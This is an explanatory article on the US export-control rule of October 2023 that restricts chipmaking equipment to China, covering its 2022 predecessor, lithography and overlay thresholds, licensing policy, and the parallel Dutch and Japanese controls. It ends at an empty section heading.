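# The October 2023 US rule on exports of chipmaking equipment to China

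## Chipmaking tools and the first US controls, October 2022

*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), or the October 2023 rule for short, is a US regulation that restricts the export to China of machines that make advanced computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civil and military uses, released the rule on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. The rule matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems are trained and run on chips from the most advanced factories, and a country that cannot buy such chips can make them only if it has the right machines. The rule revised BIS's first attempt, which it issued in October 2022.

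### How a fab builds a chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and builds transistors and their wiring on it layer by layer. For each layer, a deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating on top, and a lithography scanner projects the layer's pattern onto it. A developer washes away part of the coating, an etching tool cuts into the uncovered film, and a cleaning tool strips off the residue. An advanced chip needs dozens of these cycles, and a fab that lacks one kind of tool cannot finish the chip.

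Lithography sets the size of the pattern. The finest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a scanner can print in a single exposure is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion DUV scanner uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and puts the limit at about 36 nm. An EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanner uses light of 13.5 nm. Its NA is only 0.33 in the standard machines, but the same sum gives about 10 nm. In practice fabs stay somewhat above both figures.

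An immersion scanner can still make finer features if the fab exposes the same layer more than once. To make lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, the scanner prints every other line, the fab etches them, and a second exposure adds the missing lines in between. If the second pattern lands 4 nm to the left, the gaps come out at 16 nm and 24 nm, and a much larger error will join wires that should stay apart. The accuracy of alignment, which engineers call overlay, therefore limits how fine the features can be. It is usually measured as dedicated chuck overlay, which is how closely one machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the same chuck, the table that holds the wafer. For the NXT:1980Di, the least advanced immersion scanner sold by the Dutch firm ASML, Bits&Chips (2023) reported a figure of 1.6 nm or less. Some fabs instead double their patterns by growing thin spacers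 along the sides of printed lines, which shifts much of the work to deposition and etching tools.

Firms in three countries make most of the tools that a leading fab needs. In the United States, Applied Materials and Lam Research make deposition and etching machines, and KLA makes inspection and measurement tools. In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes coating, deposition, etching and cleaning tools, Screen makes cleaning tools, and Nikon and Canon make lithography machines. The Dutch firm ASML dominates lithography. It has a monopoly on EUV machines, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Koc (2022) reported that by October 2022 ASML was selling DUV machines to Chinese customers but had held back its EUV machines.

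### How US export law reaches a machine

BIS regulates exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An etching tool built in California is "subject to the EAR", meaning within US export jurisdiction, wherever it goes. Its maker looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN); the main entry for chipmaking tools is 3B001. The entry gives the reasons for control, which the exporter uses to work out which destinations need a licence. Ordinary goods that fit no entry, such as screws and tubing, are classified as EAR99 and usually don't need a licence. If a firm applies for a licence, the review policy often determines the outcome. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant may argue for approval but should expect a refusal.

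An end-use control also requires a licence for goods that the exporter knows will serve a particular purpose, even if those goods would not otherwise need one. BIS warns that exporters may not "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning about the end use, to escape such a control. A separate register, the Entity List, names particular buyers.

A scanner built in the Netherlands is harder for the US to control. Under the de minimis rule, it is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. This threshold applies to exports to China, but it falls to 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Under a foreign direct product rule, coverage depends on whether US technology, software or equipment was used to make the item, regardless of its share of US parts. If neither rule applies, BIS can still regulate US persons who handle the machine. For this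 purpose, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) defines a US person as a citizen, permanent resident or protected individual, a company organised under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. An American engineer may therefore need a licence to repair a Dutch machine with no US parts.

### The tool half of the October 2022 rule

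The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on 7 October 2022. One half of the rule covered AI chips and supercomputers and included the new foreign direct product rules. The other half covered chipmaking, through a new list entry, a new end-use control and a new restriction on US persons.

The list entry, ECCN 3B090, covered eleven kinds of deposition tool and no scanners or etchers. Most deposit cobalt or tungsten in a chip's contacts and lowest wires, the metal paths that carry current to the transistors. As chips shrink, these paths increasingly limit the transistors' performance. One item, for example, covered machines that can use tungsten or cobalt to fill a hole less than 40 nm wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide, leaving no void and staying below 500 °C. Exporting any tool in the entry to China now required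 a licence. BIS applied a presumption of denial, but promised case-by-case review for buyers in China with headquarters in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, the EAR's lists of allied and partner countries.

Section 744.23, the end-use control, went much wider. It required a licence for any item subject to the EAR, down to the screws, if the exporter knew that the item would help to develop or produce chips at a fab in China that made any of the following:

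- logic chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the wafer, or with a technology node of 16/14 nm or less
- NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less

An exporter who knew that goods would be used in chip production in China, but did not know what the fab made, still needed a licence for chipmaking tools and for the materials, software and technology listed alongside them. The section also covered any item meant for developing or producing chipmaking tools in China, regardless of how advanced the tools were. In its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), BIS explained that each building counts as a separate fab. If a company ran a 14 nm line in one building and a 28 nm line next door, the advanced-fab control would apply only to the first building, but if both lines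 were in one building, it would apply to the whole building.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted US persons under an existing provision, section 744.6, which already barred them from supporting work on weapons of mass destruction, though in general only when they knew that they were doing so. BIS believed that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian industry to military programmes, made this hard to know. It therefore used the rule to notify all US persons that helping an advanced Chinese fab "could involve" such support and therefore needed a licence. The restriction covered shipping, arranging shipment of, or servicing items *not* subject to the EAR. It applied in three cases: when the person knew that the fab was advanced; when the person could not tell and the item matched a listed category of tools, materials, software or technology; and when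 the item met the description in 3B090, whoever the customer was. The FAQs exempted clerical staff who only carried out other people's decisions.

BIS expected the controls to add few licence applications: about 50 a year from the list entry, 25 from the chipmaking end-use control and 5 from the restriction on US persons. These estimates leave out the many firms that stopped work instead of applying.

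### Engineers and suppliers pull back

The restriction on US persons took effect on 12 October 2022. Whalen reported in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that ASML told its US employees to stop serving any customer in China, directly or indirectly, while it worked out which fabs the rule covered. The freeze also applied to green-card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States. Pan, Cao and Qu wrote that Lam Research was also pulling American engineers out of its Chinese operations. AJOT's *Chip industry braces for 'heavy blow' from China export curbs* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam had begun withdrawing staff, or were preparing to, from Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's most advanced maker of memory chips.

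Applied Materials (2022) estimated that the rule would reduce its sales for the quarter by about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, and the next quarter's by a similar amount. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors that the company had "ceased shipments and support as required" and put the effect on 2023 revenue at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. The headline of TechNode's *Lam Research could lose 30% of revenue due to US chip restrictions* (2022) overstates the damage, because 30% was mainland China's share of Lam's revenue that quarter and Lam did not expect to lose all of it. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that ASML expected a smaller, indirect effect of around 5% of its order backlog and could keep shipping its less sophisticated tools to China from Europe.

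Some of the retreat was temporary or mistaken. Lawyers told Whalen that firms often suspend trade broadly after new US restrictions and resume part of it once they have read the rules. BIS later said it regretted that companies had halted work the rule did not restrict. It also gave some multinationals one-year letters of authorisation so that their Chinese plants and supply chains could keep running. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, nonetheless expected the loss of American support to do lasting harm, because Chinese fabs would degrade without it rather than just stand still. That is plausible for machines that depend on the maker's engineers and spare parts, though it assumes that nobody else provides that support. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School worried that a China shut out of advanced chips might flood the market with simple ones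 and drive Western producers out of that business.

### The industry's objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the October 2022 rule without the usual notice and comment, citing urgency, and invited comments afterwards. It later extended the comment deadline by seven weeks, to 31 January 2023. BIS received 43 relevant submissions and answered those on tools and fabs in the text of the October 2023 rule.

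Many commenters shared BIS's aims but objected to its acting alone. Congress had stated a preference for multilateral controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and some companies argued that BIS should first have won agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where some forty states agree on which sensitive goods to control. They worried that customers would "design out" American products. If a Chinese fab or a foreign toolmaker can replace a US component with a Japanese or European one, the United States loses the sale and, in time, its lead, while China loses little. One supplier of unlisted goods delivered faster than its foreign rivals and feared that waiting for licences would be enough to wipe out that advantage.

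Companies also made technical complaints, with good evidence. One item in 3B090 covered chemical vapour deposition of tungsten, although fabs had used such equipment at the 90 nm node and above for more than two decades. Another covered machines that put a thin cobalt layer on metal wires, which one commenter said were widely used for 65 nm chips. When BIS replaced 3B090 in October 2023, it narrowed the tungsten item and dropped the cobalt one, conceding that the wording had covered equipment the agency did not mean to control. It rejected a similar request about the tungsten-and-cobalt filling machines. The fab thresholds were also imprecise. As one commenter pointed out, "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning, and double patterning lets a machine built for larger features produce smaller ones.

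Exporters also complained that they could not tell which fabs the rule covered. A maker of components or materials may sell through several layers of distributors and never learn where its goods end up. Two exporters could study the same Chinese customer and reach opposite conclusions, and the more cautious one would lose the business. Several commenters asked BIS to publish a list of advanced fabs. BIS replied that it preferred to name companies on the Entity List where it could, but that no such list would be complete and exporters would still have to do their own checking. It also confirmed that a supplier that knew its goods were going into Chinese chip production, but not which goods were going to which fabs, needed a licence for the whole shipment. BIS argued that this put pressure on the right party, since Chinese companies that were open about what they made would be less affected.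 But a fab's openness does little to help a supplier that sells through several distributors and doesn't know which fabs its goods reach.

### Why BIS did not wait for allies

Kendler, then in charge of export administration at BIS, justified the controls to companies by saying that advanced chips allow AI to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to support electronic warfare and mass surveillance. She cited national security adviser Jake Sullivan's announcement that the United States, once content to stay a step or two ahead in such technologies, now sought "as large of a lead as possible". On that view, time spent negotiating would let Chinese fabs stock up on tools. BIS also maintained that the 2018 act allowed it to move first when national security required it, and seek multilateral agreement afterwards.

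Kendler also made the practical argument that the tools in 3B090 were "only produced in the United States", so no foreign rival could yet fill the gap. Some commenters disputed this for particular items, but it was a fair reason to start with a short list of deposition tools. It did not apply to lithography, where the leading supplier was Dutch, or to the many tools that Japanese firms also made. Kendler said that BIS would take its technical parameters to Wassenaar in 2023, but Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member. In the October 2023 rule, BIS wrote that the tools were "not yet formally controlled" under any multilateral regime, although by then the Dutch and Japanese governments had adopted their own controls.

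## What the October 2023 rule controls: tools, fabs and US persons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published the October 2023 rule in the Federal Register on 25 October, and almost all of it took effect on 17 November. The rule requires a licence for listed machines, controls goods for particular fabs and toolmakers, and restricts what Americans may do with foreign-made goods. BIS revised all three parts on 4 April 2024. It described the revisions as corrections and clarifications, although some of the changes went further. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added more tools in a separate rule.

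### One list for chipmaking tools

The October 2022 rule had put its deposition tools in a separate entry, 3B090. BIS deleted that entry, moved nearly all of the tools into 3B001, and added many new ones there. It also added machines that inspect EUV masks to 3B002, the entry for test and inspection equipment. (A mask carries the pattern that a scanner projects onto the wafer.) BIS thought using existing entries would make compliance and enforcement easier. It also expected the tools to come under multilateral controls eventually, and 3B001 already matched an entry on the Wassenaar list.

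Machines already in 3B001 before the 2023 rule, such as certain ion implanters, still need a licence for most destinations outside a group of close partners. The machines that BIS added in 2023 need a licence only for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. D:5 includes China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Venezuela. The 2022 controls had applied only to China and, from January 2023, Macau. BIS extended them to the rest of D:5 because it wanted to see where tools were going and what they would be used for. China was the only country in the group with fabs near the advanced thresholds, so the extension probably matters most as a check on machines that reach China through other countries.

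### What the machines do

Some of the new items are etchers for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. To build one, a fab stacks thin sheets of silicon with layers of silicon-germanium between them. An etcher then removes the silicon-germanium from the side while removing very little of the silicon. This leaves room for the gate to wrap around each sheet. 3B001 covers dry and wet etching machines that can remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, measured on a mix with at least 30% germanium. At that ratio, clearing 20 nm of silicon-germanium also removes about 0.2 nm of silicon, compared with 2 nm at 10:1, which would be a large part of a sheet only several nanometres thick.

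Another item covers etchers that cut straight down into insulating material, making holes less than 100 nm wide at the opening and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. A hole 90 nm across would have to be more than 2.7 micrometres deep. Makers of 3D NAND need such holes because they stack memory cells in layers and run a channel down through the stack. The item applies only if the machine also has a pulsed radio-frequency power source and gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds. A neighbouring item describes an etcher by its pulsed power, its fast valves and a wafer chuck with at least twenty separately controlled temperature elements. It gives no hole dimensions, so an exporter can classify the machine without knowing what the customer will make.

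BIS had previously controlled dry etchers but dropped the control in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement were selling them. It now argued that only Wassenaar members made the newer, atomically precise machines. That addresses the earlier problem but does not answer the industry's complaint about unilateral controls, since a member that does not adopt the same control can still sell the machines.

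The deposition list grew from eleven items to sixteen. The additions include tools that deposit ruthenium, which lowers the resistance of wires, and tools that fill the gaps between very fine metal lines with insulator. BIS also listed certain cleaning machines, because a nanometre-sized speck can short a circuit, and annealing machines that use heat to close voids in the wiring. Other items are for EUV lithography, including pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask, and equipment that coats wafers with EUV photoresist. ASML had withheld its EUV scanners from Chinese customers, so these items look aimed mainly at any attempt to build an EUV process in China.

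Many of the 2022 items described machines "capable of" a given process. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed this to "designed for" or similar words, because a machine built for older chips may be able to run an advanced step that its buyer never uses. It dropped 3B090.a.6, the thin-cobalt item, for much the same reason. These changes gave sellers of older tools some certainty, but a machine designed for 28 nm work may now fall outside the list even though a skilled fab can use it to make more advanced chips. If that machine is subject to the EAR, its seller still needs a licence when it knows the customer is an advanced fab.

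The rule's detailed list of controlled items contained errors. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the upper pressure limit for one copper-deposition step from 13.33 kilopascals to 13.33 pascals, a thousandfold reduction. It had also accidentally left EUV mask blanks, the plates from which masks are made, out of the new controls. An older licence requirement already covered the blanks, but the stricter limits on licence exceptions and on US persons did not.

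### When a chip counts as advanced

Much of the rest of the rule depends on what a fab makes. BIS kept the thresholds from 2022 (non-planar or 16/14 nm logic, 128-layer NAND and 18 nm DRAM) and combined them into a single definition of an "advanced-node integrated circuit". A chip needs to meet only one criterion, so a logic chip with fin-shaped transistors counts even if its maker calls the process 22 nm.

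BIS also settled what "technology node" means. For logic, it tied the term to a "node range" figure in the 2016 edition of the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, an industry planning document. For DRAM it adopted the roadmap's method, which works out the half-pitch F from the area A of one memory cell:

F = √(A / c)

Here c is 8, 6 or 4, depending on the chip's cell layout. With c = 6, a cell of 2,400 nm² has a half-pitch of 20 nm and falls outside the definition, while a cell of 1,730 nm² has a half-pitch of about 17 nm and falls within it. Node names are partly marketing, but an engineer can check the half-pitch of a sample chip with a good microscope.

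### Goods for fabs and toolmakers

Under section 744.23, an exporter still needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR that it knows will help to develop or produce chips in a building in China or Macau where advanced-node chips are produced. The 2022 text referred to a fabrication facility, which some companies took to mean only the clean room. The new wording covers late-stage product engineering and research fabs that never reach volume production, but not buildings where people only design chips. BIS also excluded assembly, testing and packaging, as long as they do not change the chip's technology level.

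BIS kept the separate licence requirement for exporters that do not know what a Chinese fab makes. It covers only listed chipmaking tools, materials, software and technology. For example, list entry 3B991 covers less sensitive equipment that can normally go to China without a licence. A firm selling these tools to a Chinese fab needs a licence under section 744.23 if the fab refuses to say what it makes, but not if the firm knows that the fab makes only 40 nm planar chips.

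The October 2023 regulation lists only China and Macau in its provisions on fabs, but BIS wrote in its explanation that it had extended the whole section to D:5. In April 2024, BIS again described the unknown-node requirement as applying to D:5. The discrepancy makes no difference for a Chinese fab.

BIS narrowed the provision on toolmaking. Since 2022, suppliers had needed a licence for anything that would go into a chipmaking tool built in China. From November 2023 they needed one only for items on the Commerce Control List, and only if the tool was for "front-end" work, the steps that turn a blank wafer into a finished one before it is cut into chips. The provision doesn't cover spare parts for a tool already running in a fab. Whether those parts need a licence depends on the part and on what the fab makes.

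Several commenters also wanted an exemption for tools that make older chips. BIS refused, because many front-end tools work at any node and a Chinese industry able to build them would in time undermine the limits on fabs. The reasoning is coherent, but it makes the provision very broad. A listed American component for a Chinese-built etcher needs a licence even if the etcher will only make older chips, such as those in washing machines.

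In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the toolmaking provision to supply chains that run through other countries. For example, an American firm now needs a licence to ship a listed component to a plant in Malaysia if it knows the plant will build the component into a listed subassembly for a Chinese toolmaker.

By contrast, BIS narrowed its reading of the control on goods for fabs. In October 2023 it told a commenter that the licence requirement reached back to the original export if the exporter knew that the goods would ultimately serve an advanced Chinese fab. In April 2024 it revised that answer, saying that building an American part into a foreign machine does not in itself breach the fab control, unless the companies have arranged the supply chain to avoid a licence. Whether the finished machine is subject to the EAR then depends on the de minimis and foreign direct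 product rules. For American companies that supply ASML or Tokyo Electron, this answer may matter more than most of the changes to the regulation's text.

### How BIS decides on licences

License applications under section 744.23 face a presumption of denial, but the October 2023 rule made two large exceptions. BIS would presume approval if the buyer had its headquarters in the United States or a Group A:5 or A:6 country, and no company from Macau or a Group D:5 country owned a majority of it. In 2022 BIS had offered such buyers only case-by-case review. BIS would also presume approval if a foreign-made item outside US jurisdiction did the same job, which answered the complaint that controls simply hand sales to foreign rivals.

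The second exception lasted less than six months. In April 2024 BIS reduced it to case-by-case review, reasoning that denying a licence "may not further national security" when the buyer has an equivalent option, though this seems to be more a reason to approve the application. BIS also extended the presumption of denial to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they operate.

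BIS applies the same policy to machines on the tool list, except that it decides case by case when no end-use control applies. For example, an exporter sending a listed etcher to a fab that it knows makes only 28 nm planar chips needs a licence because the etcher is on the list, but no end-use control applies. The only licence exception for the newly listed tools is for US government use.

The toolmaking provision also caused trouble for American and allied companies that buy parts from factories in China. BIS had handled this with one-year letters to individual firms. The October 2023 rule instead created a temporary general licence, which let exporters send certain goods to a Chinese parts maker without applying each time. The parts maker had to be working at the direction of a company headquartered in the United States or a country in group A:5 or A:6. That company could not be majority-owned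 by an entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The licence covered only goods that BIS controls solely for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest of its controls. It could not be used to supply a Chinese company developing its own tools. BIS counted eleven companies that would have to keep records under the licence.

The licence was meant to give these companies time to find suppliers elsewhere or apply for ordinary licences. BIS later widened it with another interim final rule that added further list entries, according to *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65*, a US Census Bureau notice to exporters. Under the October 2023 rule, the licence would expire on 31 December 2025 and be removed from the regulations the next day unless BIS changed the schedule.

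### What Americans may do

Section 744.6 still requires US persons to get a licence before they ship or service items *not* subject to the EAR for an advanced Chinese fab, or items of a listed kind for a fab whose products they do not know. In the revised text, both cases cover only fabs that belong to companies headquartered in China or Macau. For machines that match the new tool list, the requirement applies throughout Macau and Country Group D:5, whoever the customer is. BIS also stated explicitly that servicing includes installation.

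The restriction covered more countries and more machines than in 2022, but the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed it considerably for individual Americans. An American who works for a company headquartered in the United States or in a country in group A:5 or A:6 no longer needs a licence, provided that no company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the employer. A freelancer who works for both a Dutch and a Chinese company is exempt only while doing the Dutch company's work. Nobody needs a licence merely to service a listed tool at a fab that makes no advanced chips.

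An American engineer who works for a Chinese maintenance firm needs a licence to repair a Dutch deposition machine, outside US jurisdiction, at a Chinese company's 14 nm fab, and she should expect a refusal. Under the October 2023 text, however, BIS would presume approval if the foreign machine did the same job as one subject to the EAR. Every machine under this section is outside US jurisdiction, and American firms make rivals to many of them, so the exception could have undermined much of the rule. BIS changed this to case-by-case review in April 2024.

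If a Dutch firm employs her to do the same repair, she does not need a US licence for the work. The exemption covers only her work, so an American spare part in her luggage is still subject to the EAR and needs a licence because it is going into an advanced fab. Her employer must also comply with Dutch export law.

Suppose she goes back to the Chinese maintenance firm and repairs the machine at a fab that she knows makes only 28 nm planar chips. She needs no licence for the repair, even if the new list covers that type of machine. She would need one to ship a listed machine to that fab. She would also need one for the repair if she did not know what the fab made, or if its owner had started a 14 nm line in the same building.

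The exemption for employees covers only individuals. American toolmakers and the American subsidiaries of foreign toolmakers are themselves US persons, so they still need a licence to ship or service foreign-made goods for an advanced Chinese fab. An American engineer employed by Tokyo Electron in Japan therefore gains more from the change than one at Lam Research, whose employer is still restricted.

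There is a good case that the exemption opened a gap. When a machine has no American content, BIS controls it mainly through the Americans who work on it. A Dutch or Japanese firm can now send American engineers to an advanced Chinese fab whenever its own government allows it. The exemption depends on where the employer is headquartered and applies whether or not that country restricts the work. One commenter had already pointed out to BIS that no ally had placed a similar control on its own nationals.

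BIS's reason was that the 2022 restriction discouraged allied companies from employing Americans. It said allied governments "maintain or may establish appropriate controls" on the work involved, which concedes that some of those controls might not exist yet. The size of the resulting gap depends on how easily these companies can replace their American staff. If ASML can send a Dutch crew instead, the old restriction mostly took work away from Americans and did little to hinder the fab. The disruption of October 2022 suggests that replacing them takes time. But after telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, ASML expected only a small and indirect effect on its orders, which supports BIS's decision at least for lithography. ASML's experience is weaker evidence about etching and deposition, where American companies supply many of the machines and the engineers who know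 them.

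## Immersion lithography and the Dutch and Japanese controls, 2023 to 2024

The October 2022 controls did little to stop Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from selling to China. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States could disrupt China's chip industry by itself for a while, but over the longer term the policy "could have backfired disastrously" if Japanese and Dutch companies had filled the gaps. In late January 2023 the US government reached a deal with both countries. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word, because they still had details to settle. The items each government then put on its control list are the best guide to what the three agreed.

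### What Japan and the Netherlands listed

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a draft order on 31 March 2023, issued the final version on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July. METI's outline, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), lists 23 new items: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for annealing and inspection. According to Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang's *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the number of categories of chipmaking equipment that need a licence rose from 10 to 33.

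All 23 items on Japan's list have close counterparts in the tool list that BIS issued in October. Japan had already been controlling exports of much of the same equipment for almost three months, including wet etchers for silicon-germanium and etchers for deep, narrow holes.

The Japanese controls apply to every destination, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but shipments to China need individual permission from METI, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Before METI issued the final order, Nakagawa and colleagues expected that a firm with a steady Chinese customer might also get one licence for repeated shipments. In its reasons, which did not name China, METI wrote that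 it wanted to prevent military use of the equipment and supplement the Wassenaar controls, and that it had taken other countries' recent export controls into account.

The Dutch government announced its measure in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). It published the text in the official gazette, the Staatscourant, on 30 June as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and the controls took effect on 1 September. The list, much shorter than Japan's, covers EUV scanners, immersion scanners with a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nm or less, three kinds of machine that grow or deposit films, EUV pellicles and the equipment that makes pellicles.

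The Dutch regulation also covers software, technology and specially designed parts for the listed machines. ASML may therefore need a Dutch licence to send a spare part for a scanner installed years ago in a Chinese fab. The requirement applies to all exports of these items from the Netherlands to outside the EU, whatever the buyer makes. The government argued that chips made with these machines could contribute to advanced weapons, so it needed to check the end user before a machine left the country. It expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

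The Netherlands and Japan both controlled listed equipment and related software and technology. Neither country's measure included a counterpart to section 744.23, the American control on goods for advanced fabs, or to the restriction on US persons.

### Which scanners the US entry covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security put immersion scanners on the US list in October 2023, in item 3B001.f.1.b. The item covers scanners with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer if they pass two tests, for resolution and for overlay. The resolution test is

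wavelength × 0.25 / numerical aperture ≤ 45 nm

For an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the result is 193 × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, which meets the test. A dry 193 nm scanner with an aperture of 0.93 gives 51.9 nm, which does not. No dry 193 nm scanner can meet the test, because numerical aperture in air cannot exceed 1, and even an aperture of 1 would give 48.3 nm. The formula therefore separates immersion scanners from dry ones, although it has no term for immersion.

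This result depends on the factor of 0.25. CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置* (2026), a guide from a Japanese centre for export controls, lists an older Japanese scanner entry with the same formula and 45 nm limit but a factor of 0.35. With that factor, the immersion scanner comes out at 193 × 0.35 / 1.35 = 50.0 nm, which is above the limit, so the older entry does not cover it. In 2023 Japan added a separate entry with a factor of 0.25, which the Dutch and American governments also used. The limit stayed at 45 nm, but the lower factor brought modern immersion scanners below it.

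A resolution test alone would treat a new immersion scanner and a much older one alike. CISTEC had raised this with METI in April 2023. In CISTEC's *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), it suggested a limit on dedicated chuck overlay, with a future international agreement in mind. METI went ahead without one, so Japan at first controlled immersion scanners however poor their alignment. The Dutch set their limit at 1.50 nm. BIS used that figure too, but added a further band above it:

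| Dedicated chuck overlay | ASML models |
|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i |
| More than 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |

ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) lists the machine models that fell under each Dutch requirement.

Scanners just above and just below the 1.50 nm line differ little in what they let a fab do. The 1980Di has an overlay of 1.6 nm or less, which may put it only 0.1 nm beyond the original Dutch limit. If a fab prints 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps in two exposures, an overlay error of 1.5 nm makes the gaps 18.5 and 21.5 nm, and an error of 1.6 nm makes them 18.4 and 21.6 nm. A fab that can manage with the first pair can very probably manage with the second, which is a good technical reason for BIS to want the 1980i covered as well.

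### The 0% de minimis rule

The US list restricts a Dutch scanner only if the machine is subject to the EAR. In section 734.4(a)(3), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the usual 25% de minimis threshold for scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nm, so any controlled American content, even a single component, could bring the whole machine under US jurisdiction. BIS left more accurate scanners out of this provision, presumably because the Dutch were already licensing them.

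The provision applies only when the scanner will help to develop or produce advanced *logic* chips, although BIS, in explaining the rule, referred to advanced-node chips in general, which would include memory. It also exempts a scanner first exported from a country that has such equipment on its own control list. A footnote gives only Japan as an example. The Netherlands did not qualify in October 2023 because its list stopped at 1.50 nm.

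Suppose that in December 2023 ASML has a 1980i with 5% controlled US content and three possible Chinese buyers. (Set the foreign direct product rules aside.)

- **A 14 nm logic fab.** The 0% rule applies, so ASML needs a US licence and should expect a refusal if the fab is Chinese-owned. It does not need a Dutch licence.
- **A 17 nm DRAM fab.** The 0% rule does not apply, because the fab makes memory. The ordinary threshold does, and 5% is well below it, so ASML needs neither a US nor a Dutch licence.
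- **A 28 nm fab making planar logic chips.** The answer is the same as for the DRAM fab.

The DRAM result is odd, since elsewhere in the rule BIS treats a 17 nm DRAM fab as advanced. If the US content were 30%, all three sales would fall under US jurisdiction and need a licence, because the scanner is on the list. BIS would then decide the 28 nm case on its merits.

By contrast, the maker of a Japanese scanner with the same overlay and the same 5% of US content can ship it to the 14 nm fab without a US licence, because Japan lists the machine, but needs a licence from METI. The exemption depends on where a scanner was first exported from, so the 0% rule would still have applied if ASML had delivered the 1980i to a fab in Singapore in 2023 and that fab had resold it to the Chinese logic fab.

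### ASML's licences and the rush to buy

Chinese fabs had almost ten months, from March 2023 to the end of the year, to take delivery of the best immersion scanners on the market. When the Dutch government announced its planned controls that March, ASML expected to need licences for its most advanced immersion scanners but foresaw no material effect on its results for the year, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch government updates export controls*. The licence requirement began in September, but the Dutch government still allowed ASML to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines during 2023. ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect machines of this class from 2024, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters report.

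Fabs that expected to lose access had good reason to buy early, and by the second quarter of 2024 China was ASML's largest market. Those sales are not all evidence of stockpiling, because Chinese memory fabs and older logic fabs could still buy the 1980i without a licence from either government, and the new entries did not cover dry scanners. But the delay between announcing a control and enforcing it gave Chinese fabs time to acquire the machines it was meant to withhold. A scanner can run for many years, although spare parts and servicing may become harder to get.

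On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of the company's licence for the 2050i and 2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. The Dutch regulation allows the minister to withdraw a licence if the exporter gave wrong information or broke the conditions. The minister can also withdraw one if national foreign and security policy calls for it, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

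ASML did not expect the revocation to have a material effect on its 2023 results, which is unsurprising because the licence covered shipments in 2023 and the year was almost over. The company also said that, after discussions with the US government, it understood the October rule to restrict certain mid-range immersion scanners only for a limited number of advanced fabs. This reading fits the narrow regulation better than the broader description in BIS's explanation.

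### The Dutch take over licensing of the 1980i

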